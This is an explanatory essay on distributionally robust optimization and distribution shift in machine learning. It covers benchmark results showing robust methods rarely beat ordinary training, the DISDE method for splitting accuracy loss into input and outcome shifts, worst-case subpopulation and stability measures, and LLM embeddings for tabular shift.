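Liu and colleagues revised their paper in August 2025 under the title *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The new version covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. Model class and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius. In *Whyshift*, a note on his website, Namkoong describes the revision as highlighting "the shortcomings of robust learning algorithms".

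The complaint that DRO's results depend on an arbitrary set is partly a claim that users have no good reason for choosing one set over another. Namkoong agrees, and in the 2024 slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* calls the choice "arbitrary" and "primarily driven by mathematical convenience".

The evidence partly contradicts the critics' other claim, that the choice of set determines the results. The slides describe an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that varied the model class (trees, linear models or neural networks), the distance, the radius, the type of shift and the validation method. Because the analysis also tried DRO with trees, it removes much of the confound in the 2023 comparison. Model class had by far the largest effect on target accuracy. The effect of the set differed between predicting income and predicting insurance coverage.

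The choice of set can matter to each user even when its average effect is small, because a set may help on one task and hurt on another. The sets in the analysis were also similar, since each was a ball around the training distribution. If real shifts don't resemble the worst case in any of these balls, switching between them won't help much.

Other experiments in the slides support this reading. The worst-case distribution for a model trained on California did not match the real data from other states. When the researchers trained tree models on a worst-case distribution from a Kullback-Leibler ball, the lowest accuracy among 50 target states improved on the insurance task, but accuracy across the states dropped a lot. DRO was unreliable even when they judged it by the worst state. When they let only certain variables shift, performance varied greatly depending on which ones. So the changes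 a set permits can matter a good deal, even if the choice among standard balls matters little.

Others have proposed less arbitrary ways to build a set. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) replaces the abstract balls of Namkoong's early papers with a set built from the X and Y|X shifts that the modeller expects in the task. This approach requires the modeller to know which shifts to expect.

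*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses a radius but tunes it without target data. Within each group, the procedure orders the examples so that similar ones are close together, then holds out the fifth at one end for validation, then the fifth at the other end. The user chooses the radius with the best accuracy on minority groups. This adapts Duchi and Namkoong's rule of splitting the training data by outcome. It makes the choice of radius less arbitrary, but it still assumes that the real shift will resemble a difference within the training data.

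### When the important variable is missing

Y|X shifts are a particular problem for a set built without target data. They often occur because the dataset is missing a variable that affects the outcome. Lecture slides on Namkoong's website, *Week 2* (2025), give the example of average rent for a one-bedroom flat, which is $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A model that uses a flat's size but not its city will be badly wrong if it is trained in one city and used in the other.

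An f-divergence ball around the Pittsburgh data may not contain a distribution like Manhattan's. If no one-bedroom flat in the sample costs as much as $3,075, reweighting the sample cannot raise the average rent that high.

Even when the target is inside the ball, DRO may shift predictions in the wrong direction. In the earlier relapse example, ordinary training predicted a rate of 30%, and DRO at radius 0.1 predicted 44.5%. Suppose that unrecorded access to a new drug lowers the relapse rate in the target to 20%. The average cross-entropy loss is then 0.63 for DRO and 0.53 for ordinary training. If the rate rises to 40% instead, DRO is only slightly better, with a loss of 0.68 compared with 0.70 for ordinary training.

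Both targets are inside the ball, and DRO's loss on each stays below its worst-case value of 0.69, so the guarantee holds. But the adversary raised the relapse rate because the ordinary model's loss is highest on relapses. The source data contain no information about whether the drug will raise or lower that rate.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with robust satisficing, a related method in which the user sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. Its error bounds favour DRO when the size of a shift is known but its direction is not, because the user can set the radius to that size. This comparison does not show that DRO beats ordinary training, and a modeller who has never seen the target will seldom know the size of the shift.

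*When Shift Happens* (ICLR 2026) offers hidden confounding as an independent explanation of why ordinary training is so hard to beat. In hidden confounding, an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. When that variable's distribution changes, the assumptions behind many robust methods fail. The paper proves that good performance then requires learning relationships specific to each environment, not only those that hold in all of them. It also explains why adding informative inputs can help even if they don't cause the outcome. Such inputs plausibly stand in for the missing variable.

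The paper is mainly about methods for finding stable causal relationships, so it is not a direct test of DRO. But it is consistent with the WhyShift results. In WhyShift, one model had to make predictions for places where similar people had different outcomes, and a robust objective cannot recover information that the inputs lack.

### Why build more DRO tools?

The *Week 2* slides state that DRO is "not better than ERM" and that users find it hard to choose the set. Three months later, Namkoong and his collaborators released a software library for DRO. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 formulations and nine types of model, which combine into 79 methods.

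The library makes some of Namkoong's earlier proposals much more practical. For the X-only version of DRO with 10,000 examples, a baseline implementation took more than two hours, while the library's approximation took under three seconds.

The library paper attributes DRO's limited adoption to a lack of general software, but the benchmarks suggest that developers have simply seen little benefit from it. Still, researchers can use the library's tree-based versions of DRO, which are only approximately optimized, to compare ordinary and robust training on the same type of model. They can also use its sets that permit only X shift or only Y|X shift to test whether a set designed for a particular shift does better than a standard ball.

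## Does diagnosing the shift answer the critics?

In the 2024 talk in which he called the choice of uncertainty set arbitrary, Namkoong argued that DRO research had been too deductive, because researchers picked a convenient set and derived a method from it but seldom checked whether real shifts looked like the ones in the set. He proposed an inductive approach of first studying how real distributions differ and then modeling those differences. Wang, Liu and colleagues likewise write in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the 2025 revision of the WhyShift paper, that algorithms "must be grounded in the specific shifts they address".

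In the talk, Namkoong came close to replying directly to DRO's critics, and he conceded much of their case. He mostly offered a way to find out why a model had failed, rather than a better uncertainty set. Liu and colleagues had also cited Hu and colleagues in 2023, but in agreement, as one of several works in which a method performed poorly because its assumptions didn't match the data.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

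Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky introduced Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE) in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023; published in *Operations Research* in 2025). When an already trained model does worse on the target than on the source, DISDE estimates how much of the increase in loss comes from X shift and how much from Y|X shift.

The difficulty is that outcomes are comparable only for inputs that occur in both places. If the source contains nobody over 25, it holds no information about whether 60-year-olds there fare differently from 60-year-olds in the target. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S over inputs. Its density at an input x is proportional to

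p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the source and target densities. S gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both and none to inputs that are missing from either.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x with the source's outcomes, and R_Q(x) the same with the target's outcomes. The increase in loss from the source P to the target Q is then the sum of three differences:

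(average of R_P over S − average of R_P over P)
+ (average of R_Q over S − average of R_P over S)
+ (average of R_Q over Q − average of R_Q over S)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the whole increase.

Suppose that younger patients make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and older patients the reverse. Each group is then half of the shared distribution. The model is wrong about 10% of younger patients in both places, but about 20% of older patients in the source and 30% in the target. Its overall error rises from 12% to 26%, and DISDE splits the 14 points like this:

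| Step | Error | Part | What a large part suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source inputs to shared inputs | 12% to 15% | 3 points (X shift) | The target has more of the hard cases already in the source | Reweight the source data |
| Source outcomes to target outcomes | 15% to 20% | 5 points (shift in Y given X) | Similar people have different outcomes | Add a missing variable or collect new target data |
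| Shared inputs to target inputs | 20% to 26% | 6 points (X shift) | The target has hard cases that are rare or absent in the source | Collect and label such cases |

Nobody can draw samples from S directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the samples they have. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. When the two samples are the same size, each source example gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from the source. In the example, younger source patients get a weight of 0.2 and older ones 0.8, which turns an 80:20 mix into an even one. Because these weights are probabilities, they cannot become extremely large, as weights for turning the source directly into the target can. Cai and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for each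 part.

The split is partly a matter of convention. In the example, comparing outcomes on the source's mix of patients would give a Y|X part of 2 points, while using the target's mix would give 8. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions of the shared distribution made little difference to their qualitative conclusions, and they acknowledge that the line between the two X-shift parts can be arbitrary. Another problem is that if patients missing from the source have unusual outcomes, DISDE counts the whole resulting loss as X shift, because it has no source patients to compare them with.

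### Employment and satellite images

The first tests used 2018 US census data to predict whether a person had a job. Cai and colleagues left education out of a model trained on West Virginia data. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to Y|X shift. After Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

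In two other cases, the source had too many people aged 25 or under, and the target was the general population. When the source included some people over 25, a larger part of the loss came from hard cases already in it, and reweighting the same data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the source had nobody over 25, most of the loss came from inputs it lacked, and new data covering all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Reweighting could not have helped there because it cannot add missing inputs, which is also why DRO did little for typed digits when the training data contained none.

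The researchers had planted the cause in each case, so the tests show that DISDE can recognize a known type of shift. A large Y|X part indicates that something is missing, but an analyst still has to work out that it is education. The case studies also test only the remedy the diagnosis suggests, so they don't show how much worse the other remedies, or DRO, would have done.

DISDE can also use a neural network's learned features in place of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues did this on FMoW-WILDS, a dataset for classifying land use from satellite images, with images from before 2013 as the source and images from 2016 onwards as the target. They wanted to know why domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) did no better on the target than ordinary training.

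DANN uses unlabelled target images to learn features whose distribution looks the same in the source and the target. It is not a form of DRO, since it has no uncertainty set and no worst case. It reduced the loss due to shift in the features, but the loss due to Y|X shift, given those features, became much larger. This can happen when some land uses are more common in the target. If the target has more airports, for instance, the network can match the two distributions only by giving some airports the features of something else. The result is a warning about methods that deal only with X shift, and has no direct bearing on Namkoong's f-divergence balls.

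### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues also applied DISDE to a natural shift. They trained an XGBoost income classifier on 20,000 people in California and tested it on 4,000 in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy fell by 10.3 points, mostly because of Y|X shift. To find the groups where this shift was strongest, they reweighted both samples towards the shared distribution and fitted one model to each. They then fitted a small decision tree to predict the size of the gap between the two models' predictions. Each leaf of the tree is a group of people defined by a few rules, and a large gap in a leaf indicates strong Y|X shift in that group.

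The region they found consisted of college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues reasoned that these jobs depend on communication, and that most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The census survey asks about English proficiency, but the standard version of the dataset omits the answer. When they restored it, the accuracy drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from under 72% to almost 80%, and adding the variable improved results there for all 22 methods, both robust and ordinary.

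This is a bigger gain than most changes of training objective have produced, but it does not prove that language explains the shift. If people with poor English earn less in California, a model that learns this will predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, where incomes are lower for many other reasons too. English proficiency may just be a good proxy for place. The search results also depended somewhat on the type of model. When the researchers repeated the search with neural networks, the rules again picked out college-educated women working full time, but did not include occupation.

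The same variable did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic vignette, not a rigorous analysis.

They also tried collecting target data. For five types of model, adding 250 people from the region of strong Y|X shift helped more than adding 250 chosen at random from Puerto Rico. They describe this as preliminary and note that targeted collection could raise privacy and ethical concerns for marginalized groups.

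### The worst case as a measuring tool

Namkoong has also applied worst-case analysis to testing instead of training. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) measure how badly any trained model performs on its worst subpopulation. They chose testing for a practical reason, which is that robust training does not scale to large networks.

The user chooses a set of attributes Z, such as age or region, and a minimum subpopulation size α, expressed as a share of the data. The measure is the highest average loss over all subpopulations that are at least this large and differ from the whole only in their mix of Z. To estimate it, Li and colleagues fit a second model that predicts the loss from Z, average the highest α share of those predictions, and correct for the second model's errors. Instead of choosing α, a user can set a maximum acceptable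 loss and look for the smallest subpopulation size at which the highest average loss stays below it.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong had tried to minimize much the same quantity in their X-only version of DRO. Measuring it is far easier than minimizing it, because measurement doesn't require an extra variable for every pair of examples. The test also uses fresh data, so a large network can't lower the result just by driving its training losses to zero.

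Li and colleagues tested four satellite-image classifiers on images from 2002 to 2013, and all four were about 60% accurate. One had an average loss of 2.44, compared with 2.75 to 2.78 for the others. But another, a version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, had the lowest worst-case loss over subpopulations defined by the images' metadata. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51 to 53% for the others. For Africa, it was 38% accurate and the others were 31 to 33% accurate.

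A developer using the measure would therefore have picked the right model without any data from the later period. But this was a single choice among four models, and CLIP's developers had trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, which was another reason to expect it to do well. On a second task, predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the four models scored almost the same on the measure. It did show that the loss on the worst 5% of patients could be six times the average. That is useful to know, but a developer could not learn from it how to reduce the loss.

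Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question around. Instead of choosing a radius and computing the worst loss, the user names an unacceptable average loss y, and the calculation finds the smallest shift that would cause it:

stability = the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to any Q whose average loss is at least y

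In the earlier four-loss example, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, raising the average from 0.40 to 0.65 takes a divergence of about 0.22. For a model with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, reaching an average of 0.65 takes a divergence of about 0.43. The second model has a slightly worse average loss, 0.425, but is about twice as stable by this measure.

People can usually say what error rate they would not tolerate, but few have an intuition for a divergence of 0.22. However, the calculation is DRO in reverse, since 0.22 is also the radius at which the first model's worst-case loss is 0.65. The user still has to accept the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of distance, and the calculation still considers only reweightings of the source.

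Namkoong and colleagues tried this on models that use survey data to predict whether a low-income person has recently visited a doctor. They trained the models on 2015 data and allowed shifts in ten core variables, such as employment and health status. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the usual rate.

| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
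| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.87% | 0.64 | Much worse |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 | Stable |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 | Stable |

The model with the lowest test error scored as the least stable, and it did deteriorate in later years. It had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a lot over time. The measure was less good at finer comparisons. The random forest's score was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet it held up as well as logistic regression did. Namkoong and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure may still be too conservative.

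The researchers averaged the errors over people with the same core variables, so Hu and colleagues' theorem on the 0-1 loss did not guarantee that the most accurate model would also be the most stable.

### How much of the criticism this meets

Diagnosis is the best answer so far to the complaint that DRO's assumptions are arbitrary. It gives a modeller evidence about which variables changed and whether outcomes changed with them. Using that evidence to build a better uncertainty set is harder, because the DRO models in Namkoong's talk were very sensitive to which variables could shift. Users of the measuring tools must also choose settings such as the attributes and the threshold, but these choices are easier to explain and defend than a radius.

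The criticism that worst-case methods are too pessimistic applies less to DISDE, because it analyzes a shift that has happened rather than a hypothetical worst case. The two worst-case measures are still pessimistic, as the papers proposing them acknowledge. Pessimism does less harm in testing than in training, because a pessimistic test cannot make a model worse, although it can lead a developer to reject a good one.

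Hu and colleagues' theorems on training stand untouched, since the new measures only test finished models.

In his later work, Namkoong largely accepts the criticism that DRO gains little on real data, and he looks for gains elsewhere. The improvements of 7 to 11 points in the employment cases came from better variables, reweighting or new data. Comparing them with DRO's gains is unfair because DRO is supposed to work before anyone has seen data from the target distribution.

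That difference is the main limit on diagnosis as an answer to the critics. DISDE needs enough labelled examples from the target to evaluate the model, so it can explain a failure only after it has happened or, at best, during a trial. It also needs source and target inputs to overlap, because it compares outcomes on a distribution of inputs that both share. Liu and colleagues say that their method for finding regions cannot be used when the target is completely unknown. A remedy for one target is also not guaranteed to work on the next, as in the South Dakota example. DRO does give a guarantee for every distribution in its set, though that guarantee may be weak in practice.

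Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), including Namkoong, try to reduce the need for target data in a follow-up paper, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They accept that some is needed because they consider it "impossible to generalize to a completely new and unknown domain". They write each row of census data as text and use a language model to convert the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network then makes predictions from the embedding. They hope the language model's general knowledge makes up for some of the missing variables.

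They compared 22 methods, including five forms of DRO, on 7,650 pairs of US states. Among the pairs where the best method led by more than one percentage point, the embedding method did best in 85% for income, 78% for recent changes of address and 45% for public health insurance. Fine-tuning the small network on 32 labelled examples from the target state raised these shares to 86%, 86% and 56%.

Fine-tuning helped most where Y|X shift was strongest. On the insurance task it added 1.2 points on average, but 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs. The method needs few labels, but even the version without fine-tuning used 32 labelled target examples to choose its settings, so these results don't cover a target with no labels.
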